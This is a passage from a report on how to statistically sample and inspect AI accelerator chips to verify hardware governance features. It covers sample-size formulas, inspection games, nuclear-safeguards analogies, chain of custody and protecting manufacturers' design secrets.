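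## How many chips to inspect, and what a clean sample proves

Taking apart one chip can require months of microscope time, so an inspector has to judge a production run from a small sample. The usual method is attribute sampling, in which the inspector draws chips at random, passes or fails each one, and accepts the run only if none fails. A chip is bad if its governance feature is missing, broken or bypassed. The detection probability is the chance that the inspection finds at least one bad chip when the run contains a given number of them.

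### Deriving the detection probability

The easiest way to calculate the chance of finding at least one bad chip is to calculate the chance of missing them all and subtract it from 1. Suppose a batch of ten chips contains two bad ones and the inspector draws three. The first chip is good with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is good with probability 7/9, and if that one is good too, the third is good with probability 6/8. The chance that all three are good is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 0.467, so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is about 53%.

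For *n* chips drawn from a run of *N*, of which *d* are bad, the same reasoning gives:

P(miss) = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the exact, hypergeometric form. It takes account of the fact that the inspector doesn't put a chip back before drawing the next.

Following the bad chips instead gives the same answer. In the batch of ten, one bad chip escapes if it is among the seven that the inspector leaves behind (7/10), and the other then escapes with probability 6/9. The product is again 0.467. When bad chips are a small share of a large run, these factors are almost equal, and each bad chip escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N. That leads to a much simpler formula:

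Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^d

For the batch of ten, it gives 51% instead of 53%. In a run of a million chips the difference hardly matters.

An inspector usually starts from the other end, with an accepted chance of missing, *b*, and wants to know how many chips to draw. Rearranging the formula gives:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up

Nuclear inspectors use this formula to decide how many containers of uranium or plutonium to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statistics manual (IAEA 1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Somebody would have to empty 75 of them to steal 1,500 kg. To limit the chance of missing the theft to 5%, the inspector needs to check 470 containers.

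The approximation is safe because it gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. Underestimating the sample size is more dangerous. Darby, in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability*, reports that one technique used at Sandia National Laboratories for testing nuclear weapons gave samples that were too small. The shortfall was unimportant for a large stockpile but mattered for a small one.

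### The illustrative run

For the run of 1,000,000 accelerators, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Bad chips | Share of the run | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 231 | 300 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,300 | 2,992 | 4,595 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 22,763 | 29,514 | 45,008 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 205,672 | 258,866 | 369,043 |

As a rule of thumb, the sample sizes in the 95% column are roughly three divided by the share of bad chips. A sample of that size contains three bad chips on average, and about 5% of such samples contain none. The rule starts to overstate the required sample size only when the sample is a large part of the run, as in the last row.

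The number of chips to inspect barely depends on the size of the production run if the share of bad chips stays the same. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard for checking shipments for pests, lists the sample sizes needed to detect a 1% infestation with 95% confidence. They are 258 units from a lot of 1,000, 294 from 10,000 and 298 from 100,000. The number barely grows for larger lots.

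A state seeking unrestricted accelerators wants a certain number of them, whatever the size of the production run. A thousand bad chips are 1% of a run of 100,000, and an inspector who sampled 300 chips would probably find one. In a run of ten million, the same thousand chips are 0.01%, and the inspector would need to sample almost 30,000 for the same chance of finding one. It therefore makes sense to decide how many bad chips would matter before working out what share of the run they make up.

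If a rule fixes the percentage of chips to inspect, the chance of catching a problem depends on the size of the run, as IPPC warns. If the law required inspectors to examine 0.1% of every run, they would take ten chips from a run of 10,000 and 1,000 from a run of a million. If 1% of the chips in each run were bad, they would find a bad chip about 10% of the time in the small run and almost always in the large one.

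### What "95% confidence" means

Suppose the inspector takes apart 300 chips, chosen at random from a run of one million, and finds nothing wrong. If 10,000 or more chips in the run were bad, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including one. The 95% is the chance of detecting cheating on that scale, not the chance that the run is clean or the share of chips that comply. The chance of including a bad chip falls to 26% if 1,000 are bad and 3% if 100 are, so a clean sample is very weak evidence against cheating on those smaller scales.

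To estimate the chance that the maker cheated, the inspector also needs an estimate from before the inspection, based for example on intelligence reports. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a clean run and one with 10,000 bad chips. If the prior estimate was 50%, a clean sample of 300 lowers it to about 5%. The same sample lowers a prior estimate of 10% to 0.6%, and one of 90% only to 31%. Two rival governments could therefore accept the same laboratory report and still disagree about whether the maker had complied.

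The inspector also has to accept the result of the first properly drawn sample. IPPC calls it unacceptable to repeat the sampling in the hope of a different result. If a maker with 10,000 bad chips could ask for two more samples and needed only one of the three to be clean, its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 14%.

When inspection destroys the sample, the buyer gets only the remaining chips, so their quality matters rather than that of the whole lot. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) shows that the international standard ISO 2859-2 controls the quality of the whole lot and can control that of the remainder poorly. In the paper's worst case, an inspector destroys 50 items out of 90 and finds them all good. If every possible number of bad items was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 44% chance that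 at least one of the remaining 40 is bad. Even one would be 2.5% of the remainder, above the 2% limit. For large lots, assessing the remainder gives similar results to assessing the whole lot. With the same assumption and 300 clean chips from the illustrative run, the chance that 1% or more of the rest are bad is about 4.9%. The distinction would matter for a small special order, such as 90 accelerators for one laboratory.

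### When the test can miss a bad chip

The table assumes that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it receives. If it recognises a bad chip only with probability *q*, each one escapes unless the inspector both draws it and identifies it:

Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − qn/N)^d

If inspecting a bad chip reveals the problem only half the time (*q* = 50%), a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of catching at least one of 10,000 bad chips, instead of 95%. Getting back to 95% takes 600 chips. A *q* of 50% is plausible, since Puschner and colleagues found only half of the replaced cells on their 28 nm chip, although an alteration involving several cells would give a laboratory more than one chance to find it.

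The same formula applies when the laboratory examines only part of each chip. Suppose an alteration affects one of the five finest layers, and the laboratory images one of those five on each chip, chosen at random. Then *q* is 20%, and the inspector needs 1,498 chips. The imaging takes about as long as examining all five layers on 300 chips, but it destroys five times as many chips.

Doubling the sample makes up for a test that misses half of the altered chips only if the misses are independent, as they would be if dust happened to cover the altered cell on half of the chips. But if the maker has swapped two cells that look identical under the microscope, the laboratory will miss the swap on every chip. If the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the method can reveal the alteration at all, a sample of 300 has a detection probability of 47.5%, and no larger sample can raise it above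 50%. Extra money would then do more good spent on a different kind of test than on more chips.

### Sampling by mask set, lot and wafer

A simple random sample treats the run as a million unrelated chips. Real alterations tend to affect every chip from a mask set, a lot or a wafer, because factories make chips in these groups. When inspectors expect this kind of clustering, IPPC recommends stratified sampling, which means dividing the run into groups and drawing from every group.

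Suppose the maker has altered every chip in one lot of 1,500. If the inspector takes one chip from each of the 667 lots, the sample is certain to include an altered chip. A simple random sample of 667 chips would include one only about 63% of the time. It would contain one altered chip on average, but some samples would have two or more and others none.

If the maker altered only one of the 25 wafers in that lot, an inspector who tested one chip per lot would find the change just one time in 25. To be certain, the inspector would need to test one chip from every wafer, or about 16,700 chips. By contrast, a change to a registered mask affects everything the mask prints, so one chip per mask set is enough, or four chips for the illustrative run. If the foundry replaces a worn mask partway through, the inspector needs another chip made with the new mask.

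| What the maker altered | Bad chips | Simple random sample for 95% detection | Sample that is certain to include a bad chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout file | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A mask in one of four sets | 250,000 | 11 | 4, one per mask set |
| One lot | 1,500 | 1,996 | 667, one per lot |
| One wafer | 60 | 48,703 | About 16,700, one per wafer |

Scher and Thiergart would check only a few random chips. The first two rows support this, but a sample that small would be almost useless for the cases in the last two rows.

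Drawing from every lot still works well if the unrestricted chips are not concentrated in a few lots. For example, if the 10,000 unrestricted chips came from 167 wafers, each in a different lot, a sample of one chip per lot would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time, about as often as a simple random sample of the same size.

It's a mistake to take many chips from a few wafers, even though it's convenient because the packager can hand over a whole wafer at once. A sample of 300 chips from five complete wafers is evidence about only those five wafers. If 1% of wafers are altered, that sample has a 5% chance of including a bad chip, compared with 95% for 300 chips drawn from the whole run.

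IAEA proves that if inspectors apply the formula to each group using the total number of bad items, the overall detection probability holds however the maker divides those items among the groups. For 10,000 bad chips and four groups of 250,000 chips, one for each mask set, the formula gives a sample of 75 chips per group, or 300 in total. If 7,000 of the bad chips are in one group and 3,000 are in another, the inspector has a 12.2% chance of finding none in the first and a 40.7% chance of finding none in the second. The chance of finding none in either is the product, 5%.

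The same proof applies if a maker spreads its bad chips over several production runs. If it hides 1,000 in each of ten runs and inspectors sample 300 chips from each run, they have only a 26% chance of finding at least one bad chip in any single run, but a 95% chance over all ten. By the time they have sampled all ten, though, most of the chips may already be in use.

The calculation needs a further adjustment for packages with several dies. With AMD's MI455X, a state could get the equivalent of 10,000 unrestricted accelerators by altering one of the eight compute dies in each of 80,000 packages. Because so many packages would contain an altered die, a random sample of 38 would give a 95% chance of detection. But the laboratory would have to examine all eight compute dies in each package, or 304 dies in total, which is almost the same as the 300 single-die chips needed before.

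In a similar case in the IAEA's manual, the thief at the fuel plant takes no more than a fifth of the uranium from each container, and so must open at least 375 containers instead of 75 to steal 1,500 kg. The inspector then needs to check only 96 containers, but with a more precise instrument. An inspector of AI chips could run quick tests on a large sample to look for missing modules, and examine a smaller sample closely for partial bypasses.

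### Checking two published figures

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most specific proposal for sampling AI chips. It suggests extensive tests, including detailed imaging, on about one in 1,000 finished devices, and calculates that this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The figure is correct, since 1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632, but a footnote misdescribes the formula behind it. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the share of devices sampled and *n* is the number of compromised devices, not the sample size. The footnote calls this the probability that none of the compromised devices is sampled, but it is the probability that at least one is. The chance of missing the batch is therefore 37%, not the 63% that the footnote's wording implies.

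Sampling one in 1,000 chips from the illustrative run would give 1,000 chips to inspect. That sample would almost certainly include a bad chip if the run contained 10,000 of them, but the chance would be only about 10% if it contained 100, and 1% if it contained ten. Aarne and Petrie also say that the more expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, could be limited to some of the sampled devices. If laboratories imaged one in ten of them, or 100 chips, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 bad chips would fall from 63% to under 10%. An alteration that only imaging can reveal would then probably be missed. The proposal also includes other safeguards, such as independent tests of every guarantee processor.

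Wu and colleagues used a similar calculation to argue that destructive testing is impractical when only a few chips contain Trojans. They state that inspectors would have to destroy 8% of a batch of 100,000 chips with 50 altered to have a 99% chance of detection. The formula gives 8.8%, or 8,799 chips, and destroying 8% would give about a 98.5% chance. For a batch of 10,000 with five altered, they state that inspectors would have to destroy 58% for the same 99% chance, while the formula gives 60%. These errors are small and don't affect their argument.

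The two batches have the same share of altered chips, 0.05%, but the inspector has to destroy a far larger fraction of the smaller one. Under the formula, the number of chips the inspector needs depends mostly on the share that are altered. The fraction of the batch this represents depends on how many are altered, and the smaller batch has fewer. With only one altered chip, a 99% chance of detection always requires destroying 99% of the batch.

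### How many missing features matter

Nuclear inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb. AI chips have no agreed equivalent, and the right number depends on what a law or treaty is meant to prevent.

If the aim is to stop secret training of the most powerful models, a violation would have to involve many chips to matter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. It calculates that, even with a hypothetical world stock of 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would need to examine only 58,000 to 580,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that random audits would probably be enough to detect diverted chips, because a frontier training run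 needs so many of them. The same argument applies to chips that lack the required feature, and 300 samples would be enough in the illustrative run.

The argument is much weaker for other violations. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules about deploying a model or fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a new purpose). If 100 of the million chips were compromised, enough to fill about a dozen servers, the inspector would have to destroy nearly 30,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie add that an attacker might need only one compromised device to smuggle a powerful model out of a protected system. A 95% chance of finding a single bad chip would require destroying 950,000 of the million. Sampling can't protect against this, so the defence has to come from testing every chip and tightly securing the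 model itself.

An export regulator might accept a small failure rate. If location verification failed on 0.1% of chips because of honest mistakes, the rule would still make smuggling harder, provided smugglers couldn't tell which chips were faulty. The regulator could allow a few failures in the sample, but would then have to inspect more chips to reach the same confidence. This reasoning doesn't apply if someone disabled the feature deliberately, because that person would know where those chips are.

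### What the destroyed chips cost

Large buyers negotiate accelerator prices privately, so the costs below are based on an assumed round figure of $40,000 per chip. They are also based on the earlier estimate of $280,000 for imaging five layers of a 4 mm² governance feature.

| Bad chips | Chips destroyed for 95% detection | Share of the run | Value of the chips | Cost of imaging them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
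| 10,000 | 300 | 0.03% | $12 million | $84 million |
| 1,000 | 2,992 | 0.3% | $120 million | $840 million |
| 100 | 29,514 | 3% | $1.2 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 10 | 258,866 | 26% | $10.4 billion | $72 billion |

The share of the run lost to inspection doesn't depend on the chips' price. A manufacturer could easily absorb the loss of 0.03% of a $40 billion run, and probably even 0.3%. A government would find the expense harder to absorb. The 300 chips alone would cost as much as the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to add to spending over 2026–2031, so a law would have to state who pays. Sampling dies before packaging would be cheaper because it wouldn't use up memory or packages, but it can't show what the finished packages contain.

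Data centres already replace more failed accelerators each year than the smaller samples would destroy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 processors in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, owners of the million accelerators would replace 4,500 a year. Destroying 3,000 chips once would add less than a year's normal losses, while destroying 29,500 would add more than six years' worth.

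Inspectors could ask for those failed chips at almost no cost. Finding one without the mandated feature would be evidence of a problem. But the failed chips are what IPPC calls a convenience sample, so a clean result would have no confidence level, and a state with unrestricted accelerators would be unlikely to send in any that broke.

Laboratory imaging is the larger expense. At 115 days of microscope time per chip, 300 chips would keep 100 microscopes busy for almost a year. The cheapest way to reduce this expense is to screen the chips first, so that bad chips make up a larger share of those sent to the laboratory. If the screen had the error rates found in the diamond-microscope experiment, imaging 11 flagged chips would give the same 95% chance of detection as imaging 300 from the whole run. An inspector should budget for many more than 11, because the screen would probably be less accurate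 on real accelerators.

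## Keeping the sample honest against a manufacturer who plans around it

If 10,000 chips in a run of a million are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but only if the inspector is equally likely to pick any chip in the run. If the manufacturer chooses the 300, or knows which warehouse the inspector always visits, it can keep all the bad chips out of the sample. The chance of detection then falls to zero, whatever the sample size. Partial influence also lowers the chance of detection. If the inspector picks at random but sends the list a day ahead, and the manufacturer replaces nine out of ten of the bad chips on it, the sample will contain 0.3 bad chips on average instead of three, and the chance of finding one drops to 26%.

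Munich's public transport had a similar problem with ticket inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the inspectors' cost, although they checked passengers roughly as often as theory recommended. One reason, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), was that the checks weren't truly random. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

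### Inspection as a game

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that in quality control, nobody is planning around the checks. When someone may break a rule on purpose, the mathematics has to include that person's choices. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes inspection games, which are models that do this. The inspector chooses how to inspect, and the other side chooses whether to comply. The aim is to find an inspection plan that makes compliance the better choice for the other side.

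In the simplest game, a manufacturer that complies gets 0. One that cheats gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the inspector catches it. If the detection probability is *p*, the average result of cheating is:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which happens when:

p > g/(g + L)

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, any detection probability above 10% is enough. Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

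A threshold of 10% needs a much smaller sample than 95% detection. The table shows how many chips an inspector would have to examine in the illustrative run, using the same formula as before.

| Gain and loss | Detection probability needed | Sample if 10,000 chips are bad | Sample if 1,000 are bad | Sample if 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, L = 99 | 1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| g = 1, L = 9 | 10% | 11 | 106 | 1,054 |
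| g = 1, L = 1 | 50% | 70 | 693 | 6,908 |
| g = 9, L = 1 | 90% | 231 | 2,300 | 22,763 |

The manufacturer also decides how many chips to alter. If its gain is proportional to that number, altering fewer chips doesn't help it, because the gain shrinks along with the risk. Suppose 10,000 altered chips are worth 1 to the manufacturer (0.0001 each) and the loss is still 9. A sample of 12 chips would then deter cheating whether the manufacturer planned to alter ten chips or 100,000. Proportional gains are plausible if the purpose is to train a large model, but not if a few chips would be enough, such as for smuggling a model out of a protected system. If 100 altered chips were also worth 1, the inspector would need to sample the 1,054 chips given in the table.

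### Announcing the plan but not the draw

The inspector should publish how many chips it will examine and how, and keep secret only which ones. False alarms are one reason. Suppose inspecting an honest manufacturer sometimes raises a false alarm, which harms both sides. An inspector who was sure of compliance would then prefer not to inspect, and a manufacturer who expected no inspection would cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the manufacturer therefore cheats some of the time. If the inspector instead commits in advance to inspecting, with a suitable false-alarm rate, the manufacturer complies. The commitment has to be credible, so a treaty could fix the sample size and provide funding for the laboratory in advance.

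False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make compliance less attractive. If a false alarm costs the manufacturer *c* and happens with probability *a*, the detection probability has to exceed (g + ca)/(g + L). With *c* = 1 and *a* = 20%, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 12%.

### Where the payoffs are guesses

The gain of 1 and loss of 9 are invented. A regulator could make a reasonable estimate of both for a company from the cost of the feature, the size of the fine and the value of an export licence. Nobody knows either number for a state that wants a secret military computing cluster. The foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book says that deterrence questions require "political parameters", whereas the best timing for catching a violation can depend on technical ones alone. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable",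 though it says deterrence is expected to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations.

The loss also depends on what happens after a discovery. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. If the manufacturer could explain away half of all discoveries and keep its gain, the detection probability in the example would have to rise from 10% to 20%.

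It may be more useful to start with the number of chips the inspector can test, then calculate the penalty needed to deter cheating. A sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one of 1,000 bad chips, so the penalty would have to be nearly three times the gain from cheating. If the chance of detection were 95%, a penalty of one nineteenth of the gain would be enough. Governments can debate whether a penalty is large enough more easily than they can agree on a rival's private payoffs.

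### How nuclear inspectors do it

The IAEA has the most experience of inspecting states that might cheat. Each state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors group similar declared items into strata. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a sampling plan is meant to detect, with a required probability, the removal of one significant quantity from a stratum.

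The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The required detection probability varies with the material and the state, and it can be modest. For fresh reactor fuel, the glossary gives the example of counting the items and checking for gross defects with a 50% detection probability. Timing also matters, and in a report on Iran, IAEA (2025) gives a goal of detecting the removal of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

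Nuclear inspectors combine quick checks on many items with precise checks on a few. They count and weigh containers and use portable detectors to confirm that the contents give off the expected radiation. For spent fuel, Nuclear Engineering International describes an underwater instrument that detects gamma rays from caesium-137 while the fuel stays in its storage pond. Inspectors also take small samples for laboratory analysis, which measures the material much more accurately.

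According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. In 2024, the IAEA counted more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

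The match with AI chips is good on paper and poor in the laboratory:

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI chips | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory of material | List of every wafer, die and package | A chip with a bypass is still on the list, so nothing is missing |
| Significant quantity | Number of bad chips that would matter | No agreed number, and for some violations one chip may be enough |
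| Required detection probability | The same | Nobody has published a measured rate for finding a bypass on a current accelerator |
| Weighing and radiation detectors | Electrical tests, attestation and power measurements | The manufacturer can design a chip that gives the right answers |
| Laboratory analysis of a small sample | Delayering and imaging | It takes months and destroys the chip |
| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras | One production run has about 40 times as many chips as the agency verified seals in 2025 |

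The biggest difference from nuclear inspection is that weighing a chip can't reveal tampering. Someone who steals uranium leaves the container too light or has to replace the missing material with something else. Disconnecting an accelerator's licence module changes neither its weight nor the number of chips in the warehouse. Another difference is that a nuclear laboratory needs only a little material from each container, and the rest stays in use.

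The IAEA's list of ways to conceal nuclear material applies to AI chips with almost no changes. It includes false records, tampering with cameras or seals, dummy fuel assemblies, obstructing inspectors, and borrowing material from another facility until the inspection is over. A chip manufacturer could similarly borrow compliant accelerators to fill a warehouse for an inspection.

Chip sampling and nuclear inspections can also both miss undeclared production. Sampling chips from a declared factory would reveal nothing about an undeclared one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failures under the strongest version of nuclear safeguards. But an earlier version concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

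### Custody of the sample

The manufacturer should finish a batch and set all its fuses before the inspector picks any chips. If the inspector picked earlier, the manufacturer would know which chips to make properly. Once the batch is finished, the manufacturer gives the inspector a list of serial numbers with the lot, wafer and mask set for each chip. The American standards agency NIST has begun working with industry on records of this kind. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) lists two workshops on the subject and an early SEMI project on chip traceability.

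The two sides can pick the serial numbers together, so that neither controls the result. Each picks a secret number between 1 and 1,000,000, adds long random padding to it, and sends the other a hash of the result. The padding stops either side from working out the other's number by trying every possibility. They then reveal the numbers and padding, check them against the hashes, and add the two numbers, subtracting 1,000,000 if the total is larger than that. If the inspector chose 734,118 and the manufacturer 581,906, they would take chip 316,024. As long as one side chose at random, every chip is equally likely to be picked.

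The inspector should then collect the chips directly from the shelf within hours, to leave the manufacturer no time to swap them. If 1% of the run is bad, a draw of 300 would contain about three bad chips, so the manufacturer would need only about three good substitutes with the right serial numbers printed on them. Requesting an attestation on the spot would help, but it is a weaker defence than fast collection because it fails if the manufacturer kept copies of the keys.

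Some of the sample should come from customers, because the manufacturer cannot easily replace a chip once it is in somebody else's data centre. The inspector would pick from a list of delivered chips' serial numbers, visit the site and take the selected chip in exchange for a new accelerator. A military customer might refuse, though, and a state-backed maker could leave its unrestricted chips off the list.

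Next, the inspector puts each chip in a numbered container, and both sides seal it. Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras alone will ever give full assurance against a highly capable state, so it would be sensible for staff from both sides to travel with the containers.

Two sides can each test part of a powder sample, but a chip can't usefully be divided. The closest equivalent is to take three chips whose dies came from the same wafer. The inspector's laboratory examines one, the manufacturer's laboratory examines another, and a neutral party keeps the third sealed in case the results disagree. This works for an altered mask, which normally affects the whole wafer, but not for a wrong fuse or a swapped die, which may affect only one of the three chips. Both sides should therefore watch the electrical tests on each chip before anyone seals it.

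The inspector also has to track the dies that never go on sale. A state that printed seven altered lots could report that a processing fault had ruined them, then secretly package the 10,500 dies. These chips would never enter the finished stock, so sampling it could not find them. To prevent this, the inspector needs a count of all failed dies and should include some of them in the sample. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The inspector should count them again when they arrive.

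### Production oversight for flexHEG

Aarne and Petrie go further and propose supervising the factory itself. Their measures are mainly for flexHEG's separate guarantee processor, but they could apply to any governance feature:

- Where possible, machines in the factory would make only the approved design, and changing it would require permission from an international body.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor.
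- Chips from each production line would go to different test sites at random.
- Cameras would cover every facility, and each major bloc would keep at least one person on site.
- Each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

These measures add to the imaging of a random sample, and Aarne and Petrie argue that together they form "largely independent" layers of detection. An attacker would have to alter factory equipment without the overseers noticing, steer the altered chips to a test site it controlled, and then hope that the laboratory either didn't pick one or didn't spot the change. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips.

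Random allocation to customers is probably the most underrated of these measures. Suppose the state that wants 10,000 unrestricted accelerators buys 5% of the run. Under random allocation it receives only 5% of the altered chips, so it has to alter 200,000, a fifth of the run, to get 10,000. A random sample of just 14 chips would then have a better than 95% chance of including an altered one. The other 190,000 altered chips would go to customers who might notice the change. The protection shrinks if customers work together. If companies under the state's control bought half the run and passed the altered chips on, altering 20,000 would be enough, and the inspector would need to sample about 150 chips for the same chance of finding one.

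Randomly routing chips to test sites is less useful. If one of four sites is corrupt, about 750 of every 1,000 altered chips will still go to an honest one. But a chip with a hidden trigger will pass the electrical test even at an honest site, and if one altered chip passes, the others probably will too.

### Whether the layers are independent

Independent checks are valuable because their chances of missing an alteration can be multiplied together. Suppose the overseers, the test sites and the imaging laboratory each have a 50% chance of catching an alteration. If they are independent, it gets past all three 12.5% of the time, but if they all have the same blind spot, it gets through 50% of the time, as often as it would with only one check.

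*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper, rates the severity of threats from 0 to 10 when people at different stages of the supply chain collude. Hardware Trojans rate 10 when the designer, the firm that integrates the design and the firm that fabricates the chip all collude. The rating falls to 8 without the fabricator and to 6 without the designer. The designer is more dangerous because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a very rare trigger, while a fabricator has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. The paper also calls testing a critical stage, because infected chips would reach the market if somebody corrupted the tests.

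The ratings are relative, so a fall from 10 to 6 doesn't mean that the risk drops by 40%, and an inspector can't multiply them as if they were probabilities. Rekhi and colleagues also exclude the stage at which a company loads keys and settings, reasoning that nobody can add a Trojan to a finished circuit. But the fuses and keys set at that stage can defeat a governance feature without a Trojan. The same paper does treat that stage as critical in a separate example about stolen designs.

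The high rating for designers exposes a gap in the flexHEG layers, which check chips against the approved design. A backdoor in that design would get past all of them. Aarne and Petrie address this separately, by having rival states review the design or create it together and justify each choice. The production measures therefore depend on that review having caught any backdoor.

A state-backed maker can count on its designer, foundry and packager to cooperate, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that a government may also enlist the cloud provider and the user. The inspector then can't rely on any of them to check the others, and a test site run by a domestic company adds nothing to the factory's own tests. Only the checks that outsiders control still help: foreign staff in the factory, foreign test sites, the joint draw of serial numbers and a laboratory abroad. If these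 all look for the same kinds of alteration, they may all miss other kinds.

Finding out how independent the layers are requires testing. Aarne and Petrie suggest regular authorised attacks, in which teams that could include intelligence agencies try to get compromised devices through production and earn a reward if they succeed. The results would give a measured detection probability to compare with the deterrence threshold. If inspectors caught five out of 20 independent attempts, they could reject a true detection rate of 10% or less with 95% confidence. Cankaya notes that a state can rehearse in secret on copies of the inspection equipment and use only the methods that work reliably, so a real attacker might do better than the test teams.

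## Inspecting without exposing the manufacturer's design

An inspector who images every layer of an accelerator and rebuilds its netlist obtains most of what a competitor or rival state would need to copy the chip. Even a compliant manufacturer therefore has a good reason to refuse such an inspection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine.

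Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem for decades. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner can't let them learn how the warhead is built. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that American and Russian treaties largely avoided the problem by verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers rather than of warheads.

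### What each step gives away

The designer wants to keep secret the chip's architecture and any weaknesses an attacker could use. The foundry's secrets are its standard cells, the dimensions and materials of each layer, and the way it corrects its masks. Companies that license blocks to the designer, such as memory controllers, normally forbid it by contract from sharing their code. A designer willing to open its files may therefore have no right to do so.

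| Inspection step | What the inspector learns | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests and attestation | Responses, chip identity, hash of the firmware | Nobody, unless test access stays open |
| Power measurement and infrared imaging | Size and position of large blocks | Designer, slightly |
| Review of code and netlist | How the whole chip works, in readable form | Designer and block owners |
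| Review of the layout file | Every cell and wire | All three |
| Rerunning the mask correction | Models of the manufacturing process | Foundry |
| Imaging only the governance feature | The feature, its connections and many standard cells | Foundry |
| Imaging every layer of the die | Everything in the layout, after a lot of reconstruction | All three |

Anyone who buys an accelerator can learn some of these secrets by delayering it. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, imaging five fine layers of a whole die would cost about $60 million, which a state could afford. If a chip is on the open market, a rival state would therefore learn little from an inspector's images alone that it couldn't find out by itself.

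The code is more valuable than the layout because a rival could adapt it to its own foundry, whereas a copied layout works only in the process it was drawn for. A manufacturer so has better grounds for withholding its design files than for refusing to let inspectors image a chip. This reasoning doesn't apply to chips that a state makes only for its own use, since a rival can't buy one to image.

### Managed access

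Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access", a state inspected at short notice can cover sensitive equipment, restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, and ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Similarly, in American patent lawsuits, one side's experts can read the other's source code on a computer with no network connection, under a court order not to pass it on.

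For an AI chip, the two sides could agree in advance which parts of the die the laboratory will image. The 4 mm² governance feature and the 6.6 mm² of strips along its wires together cover 1.2% of an 858 mm² die. Cleared experts from both sides would study the images in a closed room, and the computers and storage would stay there permanently.

An image of one layer of the feature at 2 nm per pixel takes up about a terabyte, which nobody could memorise, but an engineer who sees it can remember a clever idea. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review of warhead inspection by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, says that letting an inspector see a result should count as handing it over. The rules could bar the experts who inspect the chips from working for a competitor for some years afterwards.

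If the inspector and manufacturer agree in advance on which areas to inspect, a dishonest manufacturer can hide a bypass elsewhere. The inspector should therefore be able to choose some extra areas at random, though the manufacturer might be allowed to exclude 5% of the die. To make it harder to hide a bypass in an excluded area, the laboratory could image a narrow strip around it and check that every wire crossing the edge is in the registered layout.

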